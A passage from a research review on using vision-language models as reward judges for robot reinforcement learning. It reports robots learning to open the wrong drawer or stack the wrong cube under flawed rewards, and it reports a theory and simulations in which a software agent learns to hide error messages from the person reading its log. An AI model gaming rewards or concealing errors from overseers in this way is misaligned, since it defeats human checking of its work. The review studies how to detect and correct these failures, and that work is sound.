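Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if such feedback favours a policy that isn't the best one, that policy must show at least one of these problems. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. Neither problem requires an intention to deceive, since training strengthens whatever earns more reward. In their examples, a software agent can hide error messages from the person reading its log. In simulations, the agent began to hide them at exactly the level of trust the theory predicted.

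Knowing what the person can't see doesn't always solve the problem. If the person considers success and failure equally likely behind the gripper, comparisons of such pictures can determine only the average value of the two. Values of 1 for a hidden success and 0 for a hidden failure fit the data as well as the reverse, and more comparisons of the same pictures can't show which is right. Other observations sometimes can. In three of four small software tests, a method that accounted for the person's limited view found the best policy when the ordinary method did not.

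The theory is about people with consistent beliefs, but it would also fit a VLM that always assumes the grasp succeeded when the gripper blocks the view. It applies less well to a judge whose choice changes with the order of the clips, as the models' choices often did in TouchBench.

### Low average error, high regret

Researchers usually test a reward model by its average error on a fixed set of attempts. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that a low average error does not guarantee low regret, which is how far a policy trained on the reward falls short of the best possible policy.

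Suppose that 1% of a policy's attempts are successes, 1% are wrong-object failures and 98% are plain failures. The reward model scores every attempt correctly, except that it gives the wrong-object failures a 1 instead of a 0, so its average error is 0.01. Under the reweighting rule with 1/β at 10, training on these scores produces about 50% successes and 50% wrong-object failures, whereas correct scores would have produced more than 99% successes. The average error was low only because the initial policy rarely produced wrong-object failures.

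## What have robots learned from flawed visual rewards?

The clearest evidence comes from the drawer task that Luo and colleagues used to test Robometer. A simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. It counts as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer falls short of that and the upper one opens more than 20 millimetres beyond its starting position. A program reads both distances from the simulator, so the counts don't depend on how a person or a model interprets the pictures.

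### The wrong drawer

The robot began with a policy learned from demonstrations. In 512 test attempts, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. Every training run started from this policy, used the same training method and gave the robot 5,040 practice attempts. The reward was Robometer's success probability at the end of the attempt in some runs, and how far the middle drawer had actually opened in the control runs.

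| Reward during training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Robometer, with its developers' training recipe | +5.7 points | +11.1 points |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True completion (control) | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

After training with Robometer, the robot succeeded in about 27% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in about 25%. RoboReward 8B did no better as a reward, although it had the lowest error on RoboRewardBench. The recipe in the second row rewards predicted progress at every step and counts the attempt as finished once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-drawer failures reached that threshold, compared with only 73% of successes.

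Chance is unlikely to explain why wrong-drawer failures rose more in the Robometer runs than in the control runs. Luo and colleagues did five runs of each kind, and later three more of each. The failures rose by at least 7.4 points in every Robometer run and by at most 4.1 points in any control run.

The rise in success also overstates what the robot learned. In about half of the additional successes across all eight Robometer runs, the robot also opened the upper drawer. Successes without that side effect rose by 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 points in the control runs.

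The result was similar but weaker for a second starting policy, which was tested in a different layout and had already had some training on both reward models. Training with Robometer raised its success rate by 8.4 points and its wrong-drawer failure rate by 3.8, while training with a control reward raised success by 13.3 points and left wrong-drawer failures about the same. Luo and colleagues also compared what the robot did in each test scene before and after training with Robometer. The robot mostly stopped making attempts that opened neither drawer far enough. Over five runs, 302 of those attempts became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes.

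### The same policies on a Franka arm

Luo and colleagues then built the cabinet at full scale and ran the policies on a physical Franka arm without further training. They tested three Robometer runs and three control runs, with 40 trials each, and gave the starting policy 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
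| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The robot trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 29 trials and succeeded in 21. It opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than the control did, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. The difference in their success rates is too small to distinguish from chance.

All the training took place in simulation, so these trials show that the learned behaviour carries over to a real robot, but not what a robot would learn if Robometer scored real video during training. Robometer's scores suggest that the result would be similar. On video of the starting policy's trials, it gave wrong-drawer failures an average of 0.59, successes 0.34 and other failures 0.01. There were only 10 wrong-drawer failures and 13 successes, so it is uncertain which of these two groups scores higher, but both averaged far above the other failures.

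### Why the usual checks missed it

Researchers commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures before they rely on it, and that the success rate rises during training. Both checks passed in the drawer task.

Robometer's overall AUROC of 0.850 hid the 0.539 for wrong-drawer failures because these were only 72 of the starting policy's 424 failures. For the other 352, the AUROC was 0.914. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, its overall AUROC would have been

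$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 = 0.76$$

which many people would still accept. Something close to this happened with the second starting policy. Over 20,992 attempts from before, during and after training, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but for successes against wrong-drawer failures it was 0.372, so Robometer usually preferred the wrong drawer. Of the 16 attempts it scored highest, 13 were wrong-drawer failures.

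The success rate rose because Robometer scored both successes and wrong-drawer failures well above average. With the first starting policy, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Under the reweighting rule from the previous section, both outcomes should become more common, and attempts that open neither drawer should become rarer. Wrong-drawer failures can therefore increase without scoring higher than successes.

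Harder optimisation can make the problem visible in the success rate. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues left the policy unchanged and trained only a small selector to choose one of 24 fixed noise patterns, from which the policy generated its movements. In two runs with Robometer as the reward, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. The problem is harder to notice in the more moderate training because the robot does improve.

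### Two red cubes

If the explanation is right, it should predict when training will make the error more common. Luo and colleagues tested this with a second simulated task, in which the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube nearby is either blue or a slightly different red. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so when the two cubes were swapped, it usually stacked the other one.

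Robometer's scores also depended on where the stacked cube had come from:

| Cube on the block | Taken from the upper position | Taken from the lower position |
|---|---|---|
| Bright red target, near-red decoy in the scene | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Blue decoy | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Each of the two red cubes scored 0.15 to 0.18 higher when it came from the lower position than when it came from the upper one. In the same position, the correct cube scored only 0.03 to 0.06 higher than the near-red decoy. The decoy in the lower position therefore scored higher than the correct cube in the upper one. Because the policy chose between positions, each wrong stack replaced a correct one, and the policy should come to favor the position with the higher score.

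Before training, Luo and colleagues correctly predicted the result for each of three placements. They expected more wrong-object stacks with the target in the upper position and the near-red decoy in the lower one. Training with Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts, whereas training with a control reward for true success eliminated them. With the two cubes swapped, the researchers expected no increase, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero.

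In the third placement, the target was back in the upper position, but the robot practised with the blue decoy as well as the near-red one. Wrong-object stacks again fell from 18% to zero, even in scenes with the near-red decoy. The robot had learned from the blue decoy's low scores to choose the upper position, and it did so in both kinds of scene. Robometer still gave the near-red decoy in the lower position higher scores than the target, but this time the robot didn't learn to stack it. What a robot learns therefore depends on the policy's habits and the scenes it practises in as well as the reward model's errors, but a benchmark score measures only the errors.

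### Forty-five false successes

The paper that introduced Robometer reported the wrong-object problem before these experiments. Liang and colleagues trained a real Franka arm, using a reward model to determine when each attempt had succeeded. They instructed the robot to put a bowl on the table, and the bowl stood in a dish rack among other objects. The robot's policy, π0, succeeded 20% of the time before training. After about 40 minutes of practice, it succeeded 85% of the time with Robometer as the reward model and 55% with RoboReward 4B.

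RoboReward declared 51 successes during its run, and 45 of them were false. It often gave the top grade of 5 when the robot had handled something other than the bowl. Each false success ended the attempt. The robot lost up to a point for every step before success, so it could gain by reaching a false success quickly. Robometer declared 18 successes, all of them real.

The robot trained with RoboReward improved from 20% to 55%, even though nearly nine in ten of RoboReward's success judgments were false. Liang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to these errors, but they did not count how often the robot handled the wrong object before and after training. Luo and colleagues later made that count for the drawers, where Robometer had the same kind of blind spot.

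The best account so far of a robot learning from near misses comes from a second task, in which the robot had to put a piece of corn in a pot and then put the lid on. Before training, the robot often dropped the corn beside the pot, and RoboReward often graded this 5 out of 5. The system then changed the robot's instruction to the lid, even though the corn wasn't in the pot. After training with RoboReward, the robot often dropped the corn into various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate was still 20%. With Robometer, which rarely made this error, the success rate rose to 70%.

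The corn result fits the previous section's account of near misses, but there are no counts of dropped corn either. The false grades may have made the robot miss the pot more often, or only kept it from correcting a habit it already had. Each success rate also comes from only 20 test trials.

### Which wrong objects go unnoticed?

These results seem to contradict Navasardyan and colleagues, who read judges' errors and concluded that judges are reliable when the outcome is clear from which object moved. Both findings can be true if a judge can recognise some wrong objects but not others.

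Unlike an apple and a spoon, which differ in appearance and name, the drawers of a cabinet look alike, so "middle" identifies one only by its position. A judge may detect that a drawer opened but fail to match that drawer to the word in the instruction. Luo and colleagues tested this by changing the instruction but not the recordings.

| Instruction given to Robometer | Average score when the robot had opened the middle drawer | Average score when it had opened the upper drawer |
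|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer clearly distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But when the instruction named the top drawer, it scored attempts at the middle drawer higher than attempts at the top one. RoboReward 8B did too, with average grades of 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one.

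Robometer showed a similar pattern for colour with the cubes, scoring the blue decoy low and the near-red one almost as high as the target. Its developers, Liang and colleagues, also gave it an instruction and recordings of two different tasks, and it chose the right recording 97.6% of the time. Its training included many instructions paired with recordings of other tasks. Two randomly chosen instructions probably seldom differ only in which of several identical drawers they name, so this training may have taught Robometer little about telling such drawers apart.

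The explanation works for Robometer but not for every reward model. RoboReward 4B gave top grades for handling objects other than a bowl, although those should have been easy to tell apart by name. LIV, an older model that compares the final picture with the instruction, showed the opposite pattern to Robometer with the cubes. In the selector experiments, training with LIV increased wrong-object stacks in all four runs with the blue decoy and in none with the near-red one. Training with Robometer increased wrong-object stacks in two of five runs with the near-red decoy and in none with the blue one.

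FailBench's strongest judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma, are also different models from the ones that misjudged the drawers. They may be better at identifying the named object, but no one has published scores for them on the drawer or cube recordings, so their general reliability on wrong objects remains an informal observation.

### Does a more accurate reward teach better?

More accurate reward models usually produce better robot policies. Lee and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks with versions of a reward model saved at different stages of its training, as well as the original model. They measured each version's grading error on held-out recordings and then trained policies with it. The correlation between the versions' accuracy and the policies' final performance was 0.83, so differences in accuracy accounted for about 69% of the variation in performance (0.83²).

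These were successive versions of one model learning the same tasks, so errors of every kind probably shrank together. The correlation is weaker evidence about two unrelated models that have the same average error, where one makes errors at random and the other makes them on a single kind of failure.

Lee and colleagues also trained a WidowX arm on two real tasks, with rewards from a person, RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The table gives the success rates over 20 trials after the same amount of practice.

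| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

On the monkey task, the gap between RoboReward and Gemini (10 successes against 2) is too large to attribute to chance in the trials, but the gaps between RoboReward and the person could be due to chance. The rewards also differed in form, with the person giving only a 0 or a 1 and the models giving grades from 1 to 5.

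The two models rank in the same order on RoboRewardBench. In one of its errors on these tasks, Gemini gave a 5, the full reward, to an attempt in which the toy monkey still seemed to be in the gripper above the towel. Rewarding the robot fully for holding the toy there gives it little incentive to let go, which could explain why it barely improved. But Lee and colleagues report only success rates, so we don't know whether the robot learned to keep holding the toy above the towel.

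After training with rewards from RoboReward 8B, the WidowX arm opened a drawer in 80% of trials, but the simulated robot trained with the same reward model learned to open the wrong drawer. The wooden box in the WidowX task apparently had only one drawer, so a reward model that can't tell drawers apart couldn't make that error there. The WidowX result therefore doesn't show how well the model would work on a cabinet with three drawers.

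A high rank on a benchmark also doesn't guarantee improvement on new tasks. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used several reward models to train policies on simulated tasks. The starting policy succeeded 55.6% of the time. After training, the rate was 53.4% with RoboReward 8B, 57.4% with Robometer, 58.9% with their own model and 60.7% with the simulator's true reward. Most of these differences are within the noise, and they trained only one policy per reward. RoboReward was also at a disadvantage because its developers built it to grade finished attempts, but here it had to score the robot every ten steps.

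### When the judge selects the demonstrations

A VLM's errors can also reach a robot through the recordings the robot imitates. Wu and colleagues collected 60 attempts at each of four real tasks, using a policy already trained on demonstrations. A VLM scored the progress visible in up to ten frames of each attempt, and the researchers used the average of the three highest scores to decide what to do with the attempt. They trained the robot on extra copies of the best attempts and shortened versions of others, and discarded the worst. They did this once with an ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B and once with a version they had trained to estimate progress.

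| Task | Before | Attempts scored by ordinary Qwen3-VL | Attempts scored by the trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Can onto cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Tissue out of box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

With ordinary Qwen3-VL as the judge, success at opening the drawer fell from 28 to 11 of 60 trials, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Success on the can task fell from 26 to 19, which could be due to chance. Both judges scored the same recordings, and the robot improved on every task with the trained version's selection, so the additional training alone doesn't explain why the drawer policy got worse. The ordinary model's scores must have favoured worse material for that task.

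It isn't clear what the ordinary model got wrong, because Wu and colleagues didn't sort the selected attempts by type of failure. It may have rewarded a gripper that reached the handle without pulling it, or ranked the attempts almost at random. Averaging the three highest scores could also favour an attempt that briefly looked promising before failing. The same model was very useful on the tissue task, where its selection did slightly better than the trained version's.

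Liang and colleagues saw a related problem when they searched unlabelled recordings for examples of a task. They divided 50 long recordings of a two-armed robot into 615 segments, used different methods to choose 100 segments each per task, and trained policies on the results. Policies trained on RoboReward's choices often produced random or unstable movements, which the researchers link to the many unrelated segments among those choices. Policies trained on the choices of SigLIP, which matches pictures to text, often reached for the right object but didn't finish the task. Both descriptions come from watching the robots, without counts of each behaviour. Policies trained on Robometer's choices succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as those from the best rival method.

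### Missed grasps and blocked views

No published experiment appears to have trained a robot on a VLM's rewards and measured whether missed grasps became more common. The drawer study offers indirect evidence. A gripper that misses the handle usually leaves both drawers where they were, so Luo and colleagues would have counted the attempt with the other failures. Robometer gave those failures low scores, and their rate fell by about 20 points over eight runs. Missed grasps probably became rarer too, because a shut drawer shows that something went wrong even if the judge can't see the fingers.

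The risk is greater when the object looks much the same whether or not the robot is holding it, as with the grapes that appeared to be between the gripper's jaws. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no direct information about contact forces or grasp stability, and may miss such failures until they become visible. A simulator records every contact, so researchers could repeat the drawer experiment with a task that ends in a grasp and count how often the gripper closes on nothing before and after training.

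There is equally little evidence about blocked views. OpenAI's simulated hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, but people were judging it, not a VLM. To test whether a VLM's rewards can teach the same behavior, researchers could train two copies of a policy, one with a camera that the arm can block and the other with a camera that always has a clear view. If only the first copy increasingly moved the arm in front of the object, the blocked view would be the cause.

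## What reduces the errors or the harm they do?

A laboratory can try to correct a judge's errors, or it can leave the judge alone and change the training so that the robot learns less from them. Most published work tries to correct the errors, but the gains have often been small or have disappeared on unfamiliar robots.

### Cropping to the part that matters

In many recordings, the gripper and the object take up only a small part of the picture. Navasardyan and colleagues tried cropping out the rest across all of FailBench, not only the assembly recordings. As before, Gemini 3 Flash drew a box around the decisive region without knowing the outcome, then judged the attempt with the fixed cameras' pictures cropped to that box.

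Balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping fixed 223 wrong verdicts and broke 160 right ones, so it added about five errors for every seven it removed. The effect varied by source:

| Source | Full frames | Cropped | Verdicts fixed | Verdicts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, simulated | 0.693 | 0.800 | 58 | 26 |
| RoboArena | 0.740 | 0.810 | 12 | 5 |
| Robometer | 0.850 | 0.900 | 11 | 5 |
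| RH20T | 0.655 | 0.701 | 41 | 27 |
| Robometer, simulated | 0.857 | 0.837 | 25 | 31 |
| BridgeData V2-Fail | 0.780 | 0.740 | 5 | 9 |
| PhAIL | 0.918 | 0.873 | 3 | 9 |

The other six sources with both outcomes each improved by two or three points. The overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0015), but about half of it comes from SimplerEnv. Without SimplerEnv, cropping fixed 165 verdicts and broke 134, a difference that chance could explain (p ≈ 0.08).

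Navasardyan and colleagues found the largest gains where the workspace was wide and the decisive object was small. They don't explain the losses, but a box can easily leave out something the judge needs. All the BridgeData failures involve the wrong object, place or state, and a judge may need to see the rest of the table to notice the error. In PhAIL, where a robot moves items between bins, a box around one bin could hide an item left in the other.

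The researchers also gave Gemini's boxes to Gemma, whose score rose from 0.768 to 0.787. When they blacked out everything outside the box without enlarging what was inside, Gemma scored 0.784. Enlarging the crop gave only 0.774. Cropping therefore seems to help by removing distractions rather than by making the decisive detail easier to see. Clutter doesn't affect every model the same way, though. The boxes that raised Gemini's score on SimplerEnv by almost 11 points left Gemma's unchanged at 0.727. On the assembly recordings, even the best version reached only about 0.65.

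### Training on the robot's own failures

Training a judge on attempts by the robot it will later judge can help much more than cropping. Sudhakar and colleagues had a policy attempt each simulated kitchen task several times from the same starting arrangement, so they could pair a success with a failure that began identically. They needed no labels except whether each attempt had succeeded. Thirty starting arrangements gave about 21,000 training pairs per task.

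The trained model was right 93.6% of the time, far more often than Gemini 3. On objects that were new to it, it was right 91.4% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a version trained only on successes.

Sudhakar and colleagues then used such a model to choose a robot's movements. The policy proposed 100 possible movements, and the system kept five that differed from one another. A video model predicted how the scene would look after each, and the trained judge compared the predictions. On a real arm, this raised success at stacking a cup on a block from 23 to 32 of 50 trials, and at picking up a Lego block from 11 to 16. With a judge trained only on successes, the robot picked up the Lego block 12 times. The difference between 16 and 12 could be chance, but it is in the expected direction. In simulation, the average success rate over 18 tasks rose from 43.6% to 49.5%, but the robot got worse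 at some tasks, such as moving an object from the counter to the stove, where its success rate fell from 69.6% to 56.8%.

A much simpler judge worked well in the drawer task. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 simulator-labelled attempts, 91 of them successful. Some attempts came from policies already trained on a flawed reward, so the examples included the kinds of failure that such training produces. In the experiment with the second starting policy, the classifier's AUROC for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures was 0.862, compared with Robometer's 0.372.

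Using the classifier's output as the reward raised success by 15.8 points, compared with 8.4 for Robometer, but reduced wrong-drawer failures by 1.2 points, compared with 3.8. Multiplying the two scores worked no better than using the classifier alone. For this one cabinet, a few hundred labelled attempts helped more than a general reward model, but the classifier would not be able to judge other tasks, such as whether a cup is on a plate.

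### Making missed grasps in a simulator

Real failures are slow to collect, and cutting a successful recording short doesn't show a gripper closing on nothing. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore produces failures in a simulator. The system plans a complete movement in five stages (reach, grasp, lift, move and place) and then spoils one. To create a missed grasp, it shifts the gripper's target so that the jaws close on air. To create a drop, it adds random rotations while the robot carries the object.

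A grasp that is meant to fail sometimes succeeds by accident, so the system keeps a missed grasp only if the object has hardly moved or turned, and a drop only if the robot was clearly holding the object above the table beforehand. The final dataset has 2,603 missed grasps and 2,295 drops among about 27,000 attempts. Each frame has a progress value between 0 and 1, which rises until the miss or drop and then falls.

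DenseReward, the model that Fang, Dong and colleagues trained on this data, misjudged progress by 0.081 on average. When they left all the failures out of its training, the error was 0.131. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.230 and Robometer 0.366, but the test favoured DenseReward because the recordings came from the same four sources as its training data and the correct answers followed its definition of progress. Its error was 0.259 on the one source with real robots. The average covers every frame of every attempt, so it doesn't show how reliably the model detects the moment when a grasp fails.

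On a real robot arm, adding DenseReward's scores to the reward raised success from 6 to 8 of 10 trials at stacking cups, and from 4 to 7 of 10 at putting a ball in a basket. With so few trials, both gains could be due to chance.

### Why the gains stay local

FailBench's results seem to contradict these successes. Navasardyan and colleagues compared each of its five failure-detection models with the general-purpose model it was trained from, and all five did worse.

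| Failure-detection model | Balanced accuracy | Model it started from |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

On average, Guardian and FailSense score so close to their starting models that the differences mean little. But training made Guardian much better at judging its developers' own kinds of failure and slightly worse at judging others. On BridgeData V2-Fail and UR5-Fail, both built by its developers, Guardian scored 0.850 and 0.742, while its starting model scored 0.560 and 0.578. On the other eleven sources, Guardian averaged 0.596 and the starting model averaged 0.639.

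RoboJev shows the same pattern, although Chen trained it on more than 52,000 attempts from many robots. It did better than its starting model on the familiar SO-101 arm but not in unfamiliar laboratories, where its AUROC was 0.890 and the starting model's was 0.900, a difference small enough to be chance. Even on the SO-101, most of the gain disappeared on the two tasks that Chen left out of the robot-specific training. On those tasks, RoboJev's balanced accuracy was 92.5% and the starting model's was 91.3%.

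Chen limited the damage by penalising RoboJev when its answers on some of the training data departed from the original model's. A version without this penalty had an AUROC of only 0.847 in the unfamiliar laboratories. Chen trained each version only once, but the result suggests that ordinary training on robot failures can overwrite some of a general-purpose model's existing strengths.

Both findings can be true, because training teaches a judge what failure looks like for certain policies, tasks and cameras. Sudhakar and colleagues tested their judge on the kind of attempts it had trained on, while FailBench mostly tested its five models on attempts from other sources. Sudhakar and colleagues report that their judge also worked on tasks left out of its training, so some of what it learned was more general, but they didn't test it on another laboratory's robots.

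Another problem with simulated failures is that researchers produce them from a short list of known faults. Pacaud and colleagues found that two models trained only on simulated failures transferred poorly to real robots. In *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model called ARMOR on four collections of failures. It labelled 91.7% and 99.0% of attempts correctly on the two simulated collections, but only 73.3% and 72.5% on the two from real warehouses. The real failures were more varied and less obvious. ARMOR's training included data from both warehouses, so unfamiliarity can't explain the gap.

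A laboratory that wants a better judge should collect failures from its own robot and test the judge on attempts that weren't in its training data. It may also have to repeat this as the robot improves, because a better policy fails in different ways.

### Adding force, touch and sound

If a camera image doesn't show whether the fingers are gripping anything, a sensor in the wrist or gripper might detect it. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) compared how well the two kinds of evidence identify why a grasp failed in simulation. A classifier that used wrist forces, gripper opening and grip force scored 0.986, while one that used a picture taken before the attempt scored 0.366, no better than chance.

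This comparison is lopsided, because a picture taken before contact can't show what happens during it. The researchers also tried other image classifiers, and they conclude that camera images mostly don't show why a grasp failed. When the robot had failed to detect the object, a single picture was enough for a score of 0.912, because an empty table or an obstacle is visible before the robot moves. All these classifiers sorted failures by cause rather than deciding whether an attempt succeeded.

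Some evidence also suggests that VLMs can use such readings. In TouchBench, giving models the pressure-glove readings as text raised their accuracy on hidden properties from about 50% to 63%. *VLA-Touch* (2025) gave touch readings to the robot's policy rather than to its judge and reports success rates up to 35% higher than with vision alone.

But no published experiment seems to have given a current VLM judge the same robot attempts with and without force or sound. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, but Navasardyan and colleagues used neither. Qi and colleagues leave force sensing to future work. The assembly recordings would be a good place to start, because their force data clearly show when a connector snaps into place. If adding force readings substantially raised judges' scores on those recordings, missing evidence would explain much of the difficulty. If it didn't,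 the small parts and the unfamiliar board would be the more likely cause.

More sensors wouldn't remove every blind spot. Pulling the upper drawer probably takes about as much force as pulling the middle one, so a force reading wouldn't show that the robot had opened the wrong drawer.

### Keeping a true signal in the reward

Some developers limit the harm by giving the judge only part of the reward. When Fang, Dong and colleagues trained a simulated robot, it received 1 point from the simulator for completing the task, plus small amounts for the progress that DenseReward reported. The model scored the robot after every *C* steps, and the researchers multiplied each score by *C*/*T*, where *T* is the longest an attempt can last. Even if the model gives the highest score of 1 every time, the scores add up to only

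$$\frac{T}{C} \times \frac{C}{T} \times 1 = 1$$

If delayed rewards count in full, a failure can therefore earn at most 1 point and a success earns at least 1. The policy did about as well as, or better than, one trained on the simulator's signal alone.

Wrong scores can still do harm under this limit, because failures that score above the robot's average can become more common. If the robot rarely succeeds, a failure that earns most of the progress points scores far above that average. This method also needs a reliable signal of success, which is often what the laboratory wanted the VLM to provide.

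### A check before training

Luo and colleagues propose testing a reward on the robot's own attempts before using it. Their check follows from the rule that explained the drawer results, that an outcome becomes more common when it scores higher than the attempts it would replace. It has four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test scenes.
2. Sort the attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures.
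3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with the average of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt, so its score is compared with the average over all attempts. For the first starting policy, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures a score of 0.61, against 0.32 for all attempts, which was a clear warning. In the cube task, each wrong stack replaced a correct one, so the score for wrong stacks is compared only with the score for successes.

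Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine training experiments. The last column of the table gives the rise in wrong-object failures, in percentage points, minus the change under a true reward.

| Task and setting | Reward | Prediction | Wrong-object failures before and after | Rise beyond true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, first policy | Robometer | increase* | 14% → 25% | 9.2 |
| Drawer, first policy | RoboReward 8B | increase | 14% → 26% | 9.7 |
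| Drawer, first policy | Robometer, developers' recipe | increase | 14% → 25% | 9.2 |
| Drawer, second policy | Robometer | increase* | 17% → 20% | 5.3 |
| Drawer, first policy | Re-rendered Robometer | no increase | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Cubes, target in upper position, near-red decoy | Robometer | increase | 20% → 69% | 68.8 |
| Cubes, target in lower position, near-red decoy | Robometer | no increase | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
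| Cubes, target in upper position, both decoys | Robometer | no increase | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Cubes, target in upper position, near-red decoy | Re-rendered Robometer | no increase | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

All nine predictions held. Luo and colleagues made seven before training and the two marked with an asterisk afterwards. The nine aren't independent tests, since they cover only two tasks and eight use some form of Robometer. Still, the check was more informative than the usual measure. In the selector experiments on the drawer task, the gap between the wrong-drawer failures' average score and the overall average correlated at 0.80 with the later change in those failures, compared with 0.10 for the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures.

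The check also requires only 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a real robot, a person can sort the attempts by watching the videos. In the Franka arm videos, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have given the same warning there.

Choosing the comparison group requires some knowledge of the policy. With the target cube in the lower position, stacks of the near-red decoy scored about 0.52, above the average of 0.34 for all attempts. The drawer version of the check would have predicted more of these stacks, but training eliminated them. Predicting this correctly required knowing that the policy chose cubes by position.

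The person running the check also has to know which failure to look for, because the attempts must be sorted by type. If nobody separates the attempts in which the robot squashed the bread, the average for all failures will hide their high scores. A laboratory with no particular failure in mind could watch the highest-scoring failed attempts and look for a pattern, though nobody appears to have tested this.

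Rare failures are harder to find. If one attempt in 200 fails in a certain way, the chance that 120 attempts include no example is

$$0.995^{120} \approx 55\%$$

and with 512 attempts it is still about 8%. Training can also produce failures that the starting policy never made, which no check of its attempts can reveal.

The labels need to be based on better evidence than the judge had. If a person labels grasps as successes or failures from the same camera angle that misled the judge, they will also mistake some missed grasps for successes.

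### Putting the other objects back

If the check gives a warning, the laboratory has to change the reward. Luo and colleagues found that training less aggressively only slowed the rise in wrong-drawer failures. They also tried scoring each attempt under both "open the middle drawer" and "open the top drawer" and subtracting the second score from the first, but the resulting score ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes.

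Their successful method, the re-rendered reward, changes the pictures instead. After an attempt ends, the system restores the simulator to the moment of each of the eight frames meant for Robometer. It moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position and leaves the robot and the named object where they were. It then takes new pictures and gives them to the same Robometer model with the same instruction.

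For "open the middle drawer", this means putting the upper and lower drawers back. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now looks as if no drawer had moved, while a correct attempt looks almost the same as before. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

Training on the new scores raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, almost exactly the changes that training on the true reward had produced. In the cube placement task where training with ordinary Robometer had led the robot to stack the wrong cube, success rose from 19% to 82% and the robot no longer stacked the wrong cube. Luo and colleagues also ran the drawer policies on the physical Franka arm. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared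 with 24.2% after training with ordinary Robometer. Its success rate was about the same in both cases.

Two further experiments helped show why the method works. When the researchers took new pictures without putting anything back, wrong-object failures increased as before, so the new pictures alone don't explain the improvement. They also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre. But the starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, and under this rule successes fell from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts.

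The method needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that records where every object is. The trained policy can run on a real robot, as the Franka trials show, but the system can't move objects back in ordinary video. A simulator with that information can often check success directly, as it did for the drawers. The method is therefore most useful for tasks that researchers can simulate but for which nobody has written a reliable success check.

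The method also hides side effects from the judge. If a robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the glass is upright again in the pictures, and the robot loses no reward. In the drawer task this did no extra harm, since the robot disturbed the upper drawer about as often as one trained on the true reward. The method corrects only errors that involve unnamed objects. If a gripper closes beside the grapes or a peg stops short of its hole, the pictures still show the same misleading scene.
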